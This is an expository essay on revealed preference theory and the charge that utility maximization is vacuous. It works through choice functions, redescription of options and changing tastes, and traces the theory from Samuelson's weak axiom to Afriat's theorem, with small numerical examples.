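# Revealed preference theory and the charge that utility maximization is vacuous

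## Choice, preference, utility and what "vacuous" can mean

Revealed preference theory, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938, starts from what people choose and looks for a ranking of the options that would explain those choices. Its central question is what patterns a person's choices must follow if the person is maximizing a utility function, which means always choosing the available option with the highest score on some fixed scale. Much of consumer economics assumes that people choose this way, at least approximately. This assumption is called the maximization hypothesis. An old objection is that it is vacuous, because the scale can be anything and so some scale will fit whatever a person does.

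### From choices to utility numbers

An option is anything a person might choose, and a menu is the set of options available in one choice situation. The economist Mark Dean's lecture slides, *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization*, use three snacks as an example: Jaffa Cakes, a Kit Kat and Lays crisps. Someone called Croft picks the Jaffa Cakes from every menu that includes them, and picks the Kit Kat over the crisps. A rule like this, which gives one pick for every menu, is a choice function.

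A preference ordering is a ranking of all the options that is complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that the rankings are consistent across options. For example, if Croft likes Jaffa Cakes at least as much as a Kit Kat, and a Kit Kat at least as much as crisps, then Croft likes Jaffa Cakes at least as much as crisps. To rationalize a set of choices is to supply an ordering under which every observed choice was a best available one. Croft's choices fit an ordering with Jaffa Cakes first, then Kit Kat, then crisps. Croft need not have consulted this ordering. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein 2023) explains that economists ask only that people behave as if they had one. The ordering doesn't have to be sensible either, so a person who always takes the most painful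 option on offer is rational in this sense.

Many choice functions fail the test. Three snacks give three menus of two and one menu of three, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible choice functions. Only six of them fit a strict ranking, meaning one without ties, because there are six ways to put three things in order. The other eighteen are the empirical content of the hypothesis here, meaning the possible observations that it rules out. For example, no strict ranking fits if Croft takes Jaffa Cakes over the Kit Kat, the Kit Kat over the crisps and the crisps over the Jaffa Cakes. The count depends on banning ties. If Croft may be indifferent between all three snacks, any pick is a best available one and all 24 choice functions pass. Osborne and Rubinstein prevent this by requiring that the chosen option be the single best.

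A utility function assigns a number to each option so that higher numbers go with preferred options and equal numbers with indifference. Here are three attempts at one for Croft, from Dean:

| Snack | u | v | w |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jaffa Cakes | 3 | 100 | 4 |
| Kit Kat | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Lays | 1 | −100 | 3 |

Both u and v fit Croft's choices, because they put the snacks in the same order. w does not, because it puts the crisps above the Kit Kat, and Croft chose the Kit Kat over the crisps. Changing the numbers without changing their order leaves every predicted choice the same, which is why economists call this utility ordinal. It makes sense to test whether Croft maximizes utility, but not whether a Kit Kat has twice the utility of crisps, because if any utility function fits the choices, so does one in which it has twice the utility and another in which it doesn't.

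In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman suggests imagining someone who lists the options on lined paper, with better ones on higher rows, and then numbers the rows. An option's utility is its row number. Utility is not pleasure, and Croft's reason for taking the Jaffa Cakes is not that they have more utility.

Utility numbers carry more meaning when outcomes are uncertain. Economists treat an action with an uncertain result as a lottery, which is a list of possible prizes with a probability for each. The lottery's expected utility, U(p) = Σ p(z)v(z), is the average of the prizes' utilities v(z), weighted by their probabilities p(z). Suppose Croft can have a Kit Kat for certain, or toss a coin for Jaffa Cakes on heads and crisps on tails. If Jaffa Cakes, the Kit Kat and crisps have utilities of 3, 2 and 1, the two offers tie at 2. If the utilities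 are 100, 10 and −100, the Kit Kat is worth 10 and the coin toss 0. The gaps between the numbers now affect what Croft should do, and only the zero point and the unit of the scale remain arbitrary, as with temperature. Osborne and Rubinstein prove that a preference ordering over lotteries with finitely many prizes takes this form if it satisfies continuity and independence. Continuity requires that, for any three prizes from best to worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Independence requires that replacing one prize in a lottery with something the person likes better always makes the lottery better, whatever the other prizes are. These conditions go beyond completeness and transitivity, and people often violate them. When 7,932 students answered a well-known pair of questions about money lotteries, about half gave answers that conflict with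 independence.

### The charge

The charge is that whatever someone does, an observer can say they wanted to do it. Croft took the Jaffa Cakes, so Croft wanted them. Had Croft taken the crisps, or given the whole plate to a stranger, the observer could have explained it the same way. The dispute is older than utility functions. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, his attack on the economists' picture of human motives, notes that Joseph Butler was already preaching against the idea in the 1720s. Hodgson (2012), in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*, uses a joke in which the chicken crosses the road to maximize its utility, an explanation that contains nothing about chickens, roads or motives.

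Sen points out that one can define interests so that a person furthers them in every isolated act of choice. The word "isolated" matters because separate choices can conflict. If someone picks x over y and then promptly picks y over x, the theorist has no ordering to assign and must conclude either that the person is inconsistent or that their preferences are changing. Unless their choices conflict in this way, egoists, altruists and class-conscious militants all count as maximizing their own utility.

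### Five complaints under one word

A claim is falsifiable, in the sense associated with the philosopher Karl Popper, if some possible observation would contradict it. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because one black swan would refute it. "Somewhere there is a black swan" is not, because no number of white swans would rule out a black one elsewhere.

Sen guessed that, if polled, some economists would call the theory of rational behaviour unfalsifiable, others would call it falsifiable but so far unrefuted, and others would call it patently false. They would probably not all be answering the same question. "Vacuous" covers at least five complaints, and someone can accept one and reject another.

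The bluntest version of the charge is that the hypothesis is true by definition. Some economists do talk this way, and Hausman quotes the theorists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who wrote in 2008 that in the standard approach "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonymous. If preferring x to y just means choosing x when y is available, and utility just assigns numbers to preferences, then nobody can fail to maximize in a single choice. But people can fail over several choices, as the 18 failures out of 24 show. *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis* (Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik 1999) splits the hypothesis into the claim that the agent has a choice function, picking the same thing whenever the same menu comes up, and the claim that some ordering rationalizes that function. Neither claim is a logical truth. Even Hodgson, who thinks little of utility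 theory, accepts that it is not a tautology, because people might not be maximizing anything. The charge seems to me to apply only to a single choice, and it fails against the hypothesis about patterns of choice.

A claim that might be false can also be impossible to refute because of its logical form. Lawrence Boland argued in 1981 that "all decision-makers maximize something" is such a claim. He reasoned that we can't verify it because we can't check every decision-maker, and can't refute it because we can't go through the infinitely many things a person might be maximizing. Dasgupta and colleagues reply with a deliberately silly claim of the same form: for every person brought up in a non-clinical environment, there is some air pollutant that, if breathed in the first year of life, makes everyone so exposed completely bald by the age of 25. One thirty-year-old with hair would refute this,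 even if there are infinitely many pollutants. Likewise, a cycle in Croft's choices would rule out every strict ranking of the snacks at once. So the "for every, there is some" form does not make a claim unfalsifiable. Boland's claim differs in an important way, though, because his "something" is looser than an ordering over a fixed list of options.

This matters because the person applying the theory draws up the list of options and can redraw it. Suppose Croft takes Jaffa Cakes over a Kit Kat in the morning and the Kit Kat over Jaffa Cakes in the afternoon. A defender of maximization can remove the contradiction by saying that Croft's tastes changed over lunch, or that an afternoon Kit Kat is a different option from a morning one. Critics therefore complain that the hypothesis can always be saved by redescribing options or tastes. Hausman shows how easy this is. If Jack prefers x to y,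 y to z and z to x, counting "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z" as two options removes the cycle. Hodgson adds that something in the surroundings always differs between two choices, however slightly, so the defender can always find a difference to cite. The defender can also appeal to unconscious desires. According to the chapter *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, one can always find such a desire behind an act that looks self-defeating. Some defenders are untroubled by all this. Crooked Timber's *The poverty of rationality* (2011) quotes one, Williamson, who tells anyone who thinks they have seen irrational behaviour, "you just have the wrong model. Think harder."

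Redescribing the options is sometimes reasonable. Osborne and Rubinstein retell a story from 1957 about a diner in a strange city whose waiter offers salmon or steak. Unsure of the restaurant, he orders salmon. When the waiter adds that there are also snails and frog's legs, both of which the diner detests, he changes his order to steak. His choices are inconsistent if steak counts as the same option both times. But a kitchen that serves snails probably knows how to cook a steak, so it is reasonable to treat steak from a doubtful kitchen and steak from a good one as different options. Nothing in the maximization hypothesis distinguishes this redescription from one made only to save the hypothesis. The philosopher John Broome proposed that outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. As Hausman observes, applying this rule requires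 a substantive theory of what it is rational to care about, which consistency alone does not supply.

Dasgupta and colleagues reject the argument from logical form but accept this one. Anyone who tests a person's consistency is also testing a guess about how that person sees the options, and when the test fails, the guess may be wrong. Since there are infinitely many other guesses, they conclude that observation alone can never refute the hypothesis, at least where the observer does not control every feature of the setting. But they also grant that testing any hypothesis raises a similar difficulty, as when a chemist blames an awkward result on a dirty flask. This weakens the complaint a good deal. In practice, the value of the test depends on whether the investigator settles the list of options before seeing the choices and then sticks to it.

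Even with the list settled, one can complain that the data at hand could hardly have refuted the hypothesis, although it is falsifiable in principle. Suppose Croft picks at random, with each snack on a menu equally likely, and an observer sees only two choices, one between Jaffa Cakes and a Kit Kat and one between a Kit Kat and crisps. All four possible results fit some strict ranking, so Croft is certain to pass. If the observer also sees a choice between Jaffa Cakes and crisps, two of the eight possible results are cycles, so Croft has a one in four chance of failing. If the observer sees a choice from all three snacks as well, 18 of the 24 possible results fit no strict ranking, and the chance rises to three in four. That probability is the power of the test. Complete records soon become impractical, since ten snacks make over a thousand menus and twenty make over a million, so real studies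 use a sample. Passing a weak test is very little evidence for the hypothesis, and this is also true of the more elaborate tests that economists run on shopping data.

A longer series of questions can be hard to answer consistently. Osborne and Rubinstein report an online questionnaire with all 36 pairwise comparisons of nine holiday packages. Of roughly 1,300 sets of answers, only 15% were free of intransitivity. The questionnaire was partly a trap, because two of the packages were the same weekend in Paris with its features listed in a different order. It also asked people what they preferred instead of observing their choices. Still, the result makes it hard to maintain that no data could count against the assumption of a transitive ranking.

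The remaining complaint accepts that the hypothesis is testable but objects that it predicts little that anyone wants to know. We can infer from Croft's choices between pairs of snacks that Croft will take the Jaffa Cakes when all three are available, but not what Croft will do if someone adds a pear, or why crisps come last. Hausman makes the same point about economics as a whole. If economists said nothing about where preferences come from, every explanation would amount to "the agent preferred it", and they could not predict how investors' preferences for a company's stock would change once it settled a lawsuit. Hodgson sees the theory's breadth as a symptom of this problem. Gordon Tullock has applied the textbook utility function to organisms from bacteria to bears, and a description that fits a bacterium is unlikely to contain much about human beings.

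Hodgson tends to conflate this with the claim that no evidence could refute the theory, but the two are separate. A theory can be easy to refute and still be dull, and Hodgson himself concedes that utility functions, which he thinks are irrefutable, are sometimes useful shortcuts in a model. Sen, also a critic of the approach, credits consistency alone with "surprising cutting power", since economists can derive several general properties of demand from it. But they need more than consistency for most of what they want to predict. Hodgson notes that Gary Becker, who applied the utility-maximizing model to family life and many other subjects, relied on further assumptions for all his testable predictions. A critic of any particular prediction has to examine those assumptions.

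## How a utility function can be fitted to any behaviour

Taken literally, the charge of vacuity can be proved. Whatever someone picks from any set of menus, some utility function makes every pick a best available option. The quickest proof gives every option the same utility. An economist can block that by banning ties, but a critic can then relabel the options or let tastes change between choices, and either move makes every pick the single best option on its menu. All three constructions work even for choices that seem impossible to fit. For example, Croft might take the Jaffa Cakes over the Kit Kat, the Kit Kat over the crisps and the crisps over the Jaffa Cakes, and then take the Jaffa Cakes when all three are on offer.

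### Constant utility

If every snack has a utility of 7, every pick maximizes utility, including the picks that form the cycle. Dean points out that this works for any data set. But a constant utility function is useless for prediction because it allows every pick from every menu.

To rule out constant utility, an observer must be able to tell when Croft strictly prefers one snack to another. The observer could assume that there are no ties, as in the count of six choice functions out of 24, or could record every snack that Croft would have been happy with, instead of only the one Croft took. Constant utility implies that Croft would be happy with any snack, so a single snack that Croft would not have been happy with refutes it. Such records are hard to get because people usually take only one snack.

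Prices make this easier. *Revealed Preference with a Subset of Goods* (Varian 1988) gives an example with two shopping trips. On the first trip, two goods cost 1 and 2 per unit, and the shopper buys bundle x, one unit of the first good and two of the second, for a total of 5. On the second trip the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys bundle y, two units of the first good and one of the second, again for 5. On each trip the other bundle would have cost only 4.

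Constant utility fits these purchases too. Economists exclude it by assuming local nonsatiation, which means that close to any bundle there is another that the consumer strictly prefers. The argument then runs as follows:

1. On the first trip y cost less than the shopper spent, so the shopper could also have afforded any bundle close enough to y.
2. By local nonsatiation, one of those nearby bundles, z, is strictly better than y.
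3. The shopper took x when z was affordable, so x is at least as good as z, and therefore strictly better than y.
4. The same reasoning applied to the second trip makes y strictly better than x, which is a contradiction.

So no utility function that satisfies local nonsatiation fits the two trips. This assumption is a claim about people that could be false, but it is mild. It requires only that, for any shopping basket, some small change would be an improvement.

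### Options tagged with their menu

If the economist bans ties, the critic can instead change what counts as an option, as Hausman did to remove Jack's cycle. *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) gives the general method, which replaces each option x with a pair (x, A), where A is the menu on which x appears. An agent who picked x from A now picks (x, A) from the rewritten menu.

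Croft's three snacks appear on three menus of two and one menu of three, which gives 2 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 9 tagged options. One is "Jaffa Cakes when the alternative is a Kit Kat" and another is "Jaffa Cakes when the alternative is crisps". Any list that places the four options Croft took above the five Croft left is a complete and transitive ranking without ties, and Croft's pick comes first on every menu.

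Tagging each option with its menu lets a utility function fit any record of choices. Choices can conflict only if an option appears on more than one menu, and no tagged option does. Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that consistency conditions then become logically impossible to violate, and are therefore of no interest. The tag can also include more than the menu, up to the whole history that led to the choice. Either way, the ranking fits every past choice but can't predict the choice from the next menu, because every option on it will be new.

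This construction is blocked if options must keep the same description across menus, so that Jaffa Cakes are Jaffa Cakes whatever else is on the plate. That requirement can be relaxed by degrees. In Bhattacharyya and colleagues' framework, the analyst decides for each option which changes of menu turn it into a different option. If none do, the result is the ordinary test, and if all do, any behaviour passes. Suppose the tag records only whether the menu had two snacks or three. Croft's picks from the pairs must still avoid a cycle, which six of the eight possible combinations do, but the pick from all three snacks can be anything. That allows 6 × 3 = 18 of the 24 choice functions, compared with six when there are no tags. How much tagging is reasonable is disputed, especially when people really do care what else is on the menu.

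### Dated tastes

The critic can also keep the options the same and let Croft's tastes change. The critic writes a separate utility function for each occasion t, which assigns 1 to whatever Croft took and 0 to everything else on the menu. Each pick is then the single best option according to that occasion's function.

Letting tastes change over time is mathematically close to tagging each option with the time at which it is chosen. A new taste for an old option, u_t(x), can also be written as a fixed taste for a new option, U(x, t), where the new option is "x at time t". An observer cannot tell from choices alone which description is right. An economist who insists that options keep the same description must therefore also assume stable tastes, because changing tastes could otherwise be used to fit any behaviour.

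Croft does not even need a new taste for every choice. Gil Kalai, Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, study how many strict rankings it takes to explain a choice function if a different ranking may apply to each menu. Two are enough for Croft. The ranking Jaffa Cakes, Kit Kat, crisps accounts for every pick except the crisps over the Jaffa Cakes, and the reverse ranking accounts for that one. They prove that N − 1 rankings are always enough for N options. Let b be an option that the agent does not pick from the full menu, and for each other option a, let one ranking put a first and b second. If the agent picks a from some menu, the ranking with a first explains it. If the agent picks b, the menu must lack at least one other option, and the ranking with that option first makes b the best available.

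They also prove that, as the number of options grows, the share of choice functions that can be explained by fewer than N − 1 rankings shrinks to zero. This suggests a way to tell a real explanation from an empty one. If two rankings explain someone's choices among twenty options, they describe a pattern, whereas nineteen rankings would have explained almost anything. But counting rankings is a crude measure, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A person who always takes the second-largest slice of cake follows a very simple rule, yet explaining the choices takes four rankings if there are sixteen slices.

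With shopping data, the critic needs to change the taste for only one good. In *Prices versus preferences*, Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015) give a consumer a fixed utility function plus an extra term for tobacco that can change from period to period. They prove that this model fits any finite record of prices and purchases if the quantity of tobacco is different in every period. This is because losing one's taste for tobacco affects purchases in the same way as a rise in its price that only the smoker can see.

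Varian had already shown that an unknown price can remove a contradiction between a shopper's choices and utility maximization. Suppose his shopper also bought a third good, one unit on the first trip and two on the second, at prices the observer does not know. If it cost 2 per unit on the first trip, the shopper spent 5 + 2 = 7, and the second trip's purchases would have cost 4 + 4 = 8. The shopper could not have afforded them, so the contradiction disappears, as it does at any price above 1. Varian proves that suitable prices always exist if the quantity of the good with the unknown price is different at every observation. He also states that contradictions can be removed in the same way when the observer knows the price but not the quantity. His proof of this second claim was wrong, but van Bruggen (2016), in *A Comment on Revealed Preference with a Subset of Goods*, supplies a correct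 one.

This is a practical problem because no survey records everything that people buy or plan to buy. Varian concludes that the usual tests are really tests of separability, the assumption that a person's ranking of the recorded goods does not depend on the unrecorded ones. However, a little outside knowledge can restore the test. For example, if the observer knows that the shopper spent less than 1 on the third good during the first trip, the two trips contradict each other again.

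### What the assumptions buy

The assumptions rule out far more when there are more than three options. Four options give six pairs, four triples and one menu of four, so there are 2⁶ × 3⁴ × 4 = 20,736 choice functions, of which only 24 fit a strict ordering. Giarlotta, Petralia and Watson (2022), in *Bounded rationality is rare*, work out the share that fits for up to six options:

| Options | Possible choice functions | Fit a strict ordering | Share |
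| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 24 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 20,736 | 24 | 0.0012 |
| 5 | 309,586,821,120 | 120 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 6 | about 10²⁸ | 720 | 6 × 10⁻²⁶ |

A utility function can be fitted to a choice function exactly when the choice function satisfies condition alpha, also called Chernoff's condition, which requires that an option picked from a menu is still picked when other options are removed. Croft violates this condition by choosing the Jaffa Cakes when all three snacks are available but the crisps when only the Jaffa Cakes and crisps are.

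Fixed, strict rankings of four options can produce only 24 of the 20,736 possible choice functions. If the critic may treat an option as a different one in each menu where it appears, utility maximization can fit all 20,736. The four options then become 28, and whatever the agent does, some ranking puts the 11 that the agent chose above the 17 that the agent rejected. Allowing unlimited ties or a new taste for every choice has the same effect. Excluding the other 20,712 choice functions therefore requires assuming that options stay the same across menus, that ties are limited, and that tastes are stable, because completely dropping any one of these assumptions allows every choice function.

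These shares treat every choice function as equally likely, but people do not choose at random. The share that fits measures how much the hypothesis rules out, and only data can show whether people make the choices it rules out. Akgün and Gerasimou (2026), in *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, analyse an experiment on Ravelry, a social network for knitters. The 277 participants, most of them older women, picked from all 11 menus that can be made from four knitted dresses. The choices of 195 participants (70.4%) fit a strict ordering exactly. If all 277 had picked at random, we would expect fewer than one to fit.

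Relaxing the assumptions only part of the way can account for most of the other 82 knitters. In one model of limited attention, people have a fixed strict ranking but may overlook some of the options, and removing an option they had overlooked does not change which ones they notice. Akgün and Gerasimou find that this model fits 75 of the 82 exactly. However, Giarlotta and colleagues count 7,776 choice functions on four options that are compatible with the model, which is three-eighths of the total. The model therefore rules out some behaviour, but far less than the model with full attention does, so its success with these knitters is weaker evidence.

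Utility maximization therefore gets its empirical content from the restrictions, and the dispute is about who may impose them and on what grounds. Those grounds have to come from outside the record of choices, because any record can be made to fit utility maximization once the critic is free to drop a restriction. Adams and colleagues, for instance, used knowledge about smokers to decide which assumption to relax and by how much. They let the taste for tobacco vary because people had learned that smoking was bad for them, and then looked for the smallest changes in taste that would explain British households' purchases since 1980.

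To describe someone's options, an economist needs to know what that person cares about. Bhattacharyya and colleagues deny that inconsistent choices prove someone irrational. But they also reject the idea that whenever choices look inconsistent, the description must have left out something that mattered to the person, which would excuse every inconsistency. On their account, an economist can say at most that the choices are incoherent if the description captures everything the person cares about.

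## From Samuelson's 1938 axiom to Afriat's theorem

Samuelson started from the same complaint as the critics, writing in *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938) that utility could explain behaviour only in a circular sense once economists had stopped treating it as a psychological quantity. He wanted a theory of demand that did not mention utility. Over the next thirty years, he and others strengthened his restriction on purchases until it had the same consequences as utility maximization. This brought utility back into demand theory, but it also settled which parts of utility theory a record of purchases can refute.

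### Demand without utility

For decades, economists had been trying to assume less about utility. In the 1870s William Stanley Jevons treated it as a quantity to which each good adds separately. In the 1900s Vilfredo Pareto argued that a ranking was enough, and in 1934 John Hicks and Roy Allen tried to assume even less. They worked with the marginal rate of substitution, the amount of one good that would just make up for losing a little of another. *History of consumer demand theory 1871-1971* (Moscati 2005) recounts that they had to assume that someone with plenty of bread and few apples would give up a lot of bread for another apple, but less and less for each further apple. Their only defence of this assumption was that experience had not contradicted it. Samuelson objected that if people cannot observe their own utility by introspection, many will doubt that they can observe these rates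 either. He also thought it circular to assume the rates because they lead to plausible demand.

Samuelson assumed instead that the consumer buys one particular bundle for each combination of prices and income, and spends the whole income on it. Write p·x for the cost of bundle x at prices p. Suppose the consumer buys x at prices p and a different bundle y at prices p′. The weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP) then requires:

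if p·y ≤ p·x, then p′·x > p′·y.

Under Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), a consumer who bought x when y was affordable buys y only when x is too expensive. The axiom doesn't refer to the consumer's mind, but it still restricts what the consumer can buy. One implication is that only relative prices and real income matter. Doubling all prices and the consumer's income leaves the same bundles affordable. If the consumer then bought something different, each of the two bundles would have been affordable when the consumer bought the other, which WARP forbids.

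WARP also implies a version of the law of demand:

1. The consumer buys x at prices p. The price of bread then rises, and the consumer receives just enough extra income to afford x at the new prices p′.
2. The consumer switches to a different bundle y. Since y uses up the new income, p′·y = p′·x.
3. The consumer bought y when x was affordable, so by WARP y was too expensive before: p·y > p·x.
4. Subtracting gives (p′ − p)·(y − x) < 0. Only the price of bread has changed, so this is the rise in the price of bread multiplied by the change in the amount of bread, and the consumer must be buying less bread.

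The extra income is essential because a rise in the price of bread would otherwise make the consumer poorer, and a poor household may respond by giving up meat and eating more bread.

Utility maximization implies one further property of demand that WARP does not. If the consumer is compensated for each price change, a small rise in the price of bread must affect purchases of apples at the same rate as a small rise in the price of apples affects purchases of bread. Economists call this Slutsky symmetry, after Eugen Slutsky, who derived it in 1915. Samuelson knew about the gap, but remarked in 1938 that he could not see that it was an important problem, particularly for anyone willing to give up utility (quoted in Beck 2024, *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*).

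### Indifference curves from purchases

In 1948 Samuelson put the axiom to a different use. In the paper that introduced the phrase "revealed preference", he showed how to draw a consumer's indifference curves from purchases of two goods. An indifference curve joins bundles that the consumer likes equally. Suppose an observer knows, for every bundle, the prices at which the consumer would buy it. The curve through a bundle x can then be found as follows:

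1. Draw the budget line on which the consumer buys x, and move a short way along it to another bundle. The consumer could have had this bundle and took x, so it is worse than x.
2. Find the budget line on which the consumer would buy the new bundle, move a short way along that line, and repeat. This traces a jagged line of bundles, each worse than the one before.
3. Start again from x, but now always move to a bundle whose own budget line passes through the bundle before it. This traces a jagged line of bundles, each better than the one before.
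4. Make the steps shorter. The two jagged lines close in on a single curve, which is the indifference curve through x.

The method depends on chains, because the consumer may never face a choice between x and the tenth bundle on the lower line, and the observer can rank them only through the eight in between. This causes no trouble with two goods, but with three or more, the consumer's rates of exchange at each bundle may not fit together into indifference surfaces, even if the observer knows them all. A consumer might make a series of small swaps, each at a rate that seems fair, and end up with less of everything than at the start. The integrability problem is to work out when the rates do fit together.

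### From pairs to chains

Hendrik Houthakker solved the problem in 1950 by applying Samuelson's condition to chains. The strong axiom of revealed preference (SARP) requires that if a consumer reveals a preference for x over y, y over z, and so on down to some last bundle, the consumer never reveals a preference for that last bundle over x. Houthakker showed that, given some technical conditions, a demand function that satisfies SARP comes from maximizing a utility function, so Slutsky symmetry follows too.

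Three shopping trips show what WARP misses. A shopper has 2 to spend each day and buys one piece of fruit:

| Day | Apple | Pear | Plum | Purchase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | 3 | 2 | 1 | a pear |
| Tuesday | 1 | 3 | 2 | a plum |
| Wednesday | 2 | 1 | 3 | an apple |

The shopper bought a pear on Monday when a plum was affordable, a plum on Tuesday when an apple was affordable, and an apple on Wednesday when a pear was affordable. The purchases therefore rank pears above plums, plums above apples and apples above pears. They satisfy WARP, which compares two purchases at a time, because no two of them conflict. Monday's and Tuesday's purchases, for instance, are consistent because a pear was too expensive on Tuesday. Together, the three purchases violate SARP, which rules out such cycles.

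Hugh Rose proved in 1958 that this cannot happen with two goods. Plot three bundles a, b and c on a graph with bread along the bottom and apples up the side, so that a has the least bread and c the most. Suppose the consumer could afford b when buying a, c when buying b, and a when buying c. There are two cases:

- If b lies on or above the straight line from a to c, the budget line through a must be high enough to reach b, and is therefore high enough to reach c as well. So a and c were each affordable when the consumer bought the other, which violates WARP.
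- If b lies below that line, the budget on which the consumer bought c covers both a and c, so it covers everything on or below the line between them, including b. So b and c were each affordable when the consumer bought the other, which also violates WARP.

The same argument works for a cycle in the other direction, and Rose's proof covers cycles of any length. The argument fails with three goods because the bundles no longer have to line up from left to right. In 1960 David Gale proved that WARP is not enough in that case by constructing a complete demand function for three goods that satisfies WARP but that no utility function generates. Sakai (2022), in *Consumer Decisions and Revealed Preference*, identifies the condition that has to be added to WARP. At fixed prices, there must be no range of incomes over which chains of purchases rank what the consumer buys both above and below some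 given bundle.

Kenneth Arrow (1959) showed that the gap between the two axioms comes from the menus economists had concentrated on. If the observer sees a choice from every menu of two or three options, WARP alone guarantees a preference ordering. If the shopper were offered one pear, one plum or one apple, any choice would contradict an earlier purchase. Taking the pear, for example, would contradict Wednesday's purchase of an apple when a pear was affordable. But shops do not offer only those three bundles, since any budget that covers all three covers countless others too. For complete records like Croft's, WARP and SARP permit the same six choice functions out of 24.

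Marcel Richter (1966) dealt with arbitrary collections of menus. His congruence axiom says that if a chain of choices ranks x at least as high as y, and the agent would choose y from a menu that also contains x, then the agent would be just as willing to choose x. Richter proved that choices satisfy this axiom exactly when some preference ordering accounts for all of them. The ranking given by the chains may leave many options uncompared, but by a theorem of Edward Szpilrajn, it can be completed without reversing any of its strict comparisons.

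Richter's theorem supplies an ordering, but not every ordering can be represented by a utility function. Someone who always prefers more bread, and considers apples only to break ties, has a complete and transitive ranking of all bundles, yet no utility function can represent it. Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2013) point out in *A Unified Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* that the theorem also assumes the observer knows every option the agent would have been willing to choose from each menu. This is a strong assumption, because a till receipt records only the option the agent actually chose.

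### Afriat's theorem

Sydney Afriat (1967) asked what can be learned from a finite set of a consumer's purchases. Each observation t lists the prices pₜ and the bundle xₜ that the consumer bought. The consumer reveals a preference for xₜ over another bundle if that bundle cost no more than xₜ at prices pₜ, and a strict preference if it cost less. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) says that if a chain of revealed preferences leads from one bundle to another, the consumer has not revealed a strict preference for the second bundle over the first. Afriat used an equivalent condition that he called cyclical consistency, and Varian later gave GARP its name.

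GARP is less strict than SARP because it allows indifference. If bread costs 1 and apples cost 2, a shopper with 6 to spend might buy four loaves and one apple this week and two loaves and two apples next week. This violates SARP, but under GARP it means that the shopper likes the two bundles equally.

Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, state the theorem as the equivalence of four claims about any finite set of receipts:

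1. Some preference ordering that satisfies local nonsatiation rationalizes the purchases.
2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each per receipt, such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of receipts s and t.
4. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalizes the purchases.

The conditions in the third claim are the Afriat inequalities. Here uₜ is the utility of the bundle on receipt t, and λₜ is roughly the extra utility that one more unit of money would have brought on that occasion. Under the inequalities, another bundle's utility can exceed uₜ by at most the extra money it would have cost, converted into utility at the rate λₜ. If the other bundle would have cost less, its utility must be lower than uₜ by at least the saving, converted at the same rate.

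For example, in March bread costs 1 and apples cost 2, and a shopper buys four loaves and one apple for 6. In April bread costs 2 and apples cost 1, and the shopper buys one loaf and two apples for 4. At March prices April's bundle would have cost 5, a saving of 1. At April prices March's bundle would have cost 9, which is 5 more than the shopper spent. The inequalities are therefore:

- u(April) ≤ u(March) − λ(March)
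- u(March) ≤ u(April) + 5λ(April)

One solution sets both λs to 1, u(April) to 0 and u(March) to 2. To get a utility function from this, calculate for each receipt the highest utility that its inequality would allow a bundle to have, and take the lowest of these ceilings:

U(x) = minₜ {uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ)}

For b loaves and a apples, this gives U = min{b + 2a, 2b + a} − 4. The March purchase has a utility of 2, the highest of any bundle the shopper could afford that month, because every affordable bundle had b + 2a ≤ 6. The April purchase has a utility of 0, which was also the highest the shopper could afford that month. Other utility functions fit the receipts too. With both λs at 1 and u(April) at 0, any value of u(March) from 1 to 5 would have worked.

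When GARP fails, as it does for Varian's shopper, the inequalities have no solution. On each of those two trips the other bundle would have cost 1 less, so adding the inequalities gives 0 ≤ −λ₁ − λ₂, which is impossible if both λs are positive. Local nonsatiation makes them positive. If they could be zero, constant utility would satisfy every inequality.

The hard part of the proof is showing that GARP guarantees a solution. The argument is simplest when there are no ties. GARP then lets the observer list the bundles from best to worst so that no bundle was affordable when the consumer bought one further down the list. The observer gives the top bundle any utility and any positive λ, then works downwards. Without disturbing the earlier inequalities, the observer gives each new bundle a utility low enough to satisfy the inequalities on the receipts above it, then a λ large enough to satisfy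 those on its own receipt. A large enough λ always exists because the bundles above it were all too expensive when the consumer bought it.

### What purchases cannot refute

The first claim in Afriat's theorem assumes much less than the fourth. The first requires only that a consumer's purchases fit an ordering with local nonsatiation, while the fourth requires that they fit a utility function that is continuous, concave and strictly increasing. A continuous function has no sudden jumps, a concave one assigns a half-and-half mixture of two bundles at least the average of their utilities, and a strictly increasing one rises whenever the consumer gets more of any good. Yet any purchases that meet the first requirement also meet the fourth. A finite record of purchases from ordinary budgets can therefore never refute these three properties without refuting utility maximization altogether.

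Samuelson had criticized Hicks and Allen for assuming a falling rate of substitution, which means that indifference curves have no dents. He asked what grounds there were for believing this. Afriat's theorem shows that purchases at fixed prices can't provide evidence for or against it. The consumer never needs to buy a bundle inside a dent, because a bundle on one side or the other is always at least as good and no more expensive. The charge of vacuity is therefore correct about this part of the theory when prices are fixed. But a bulk discount bends the budget line, and purchases can then reveal a dent.

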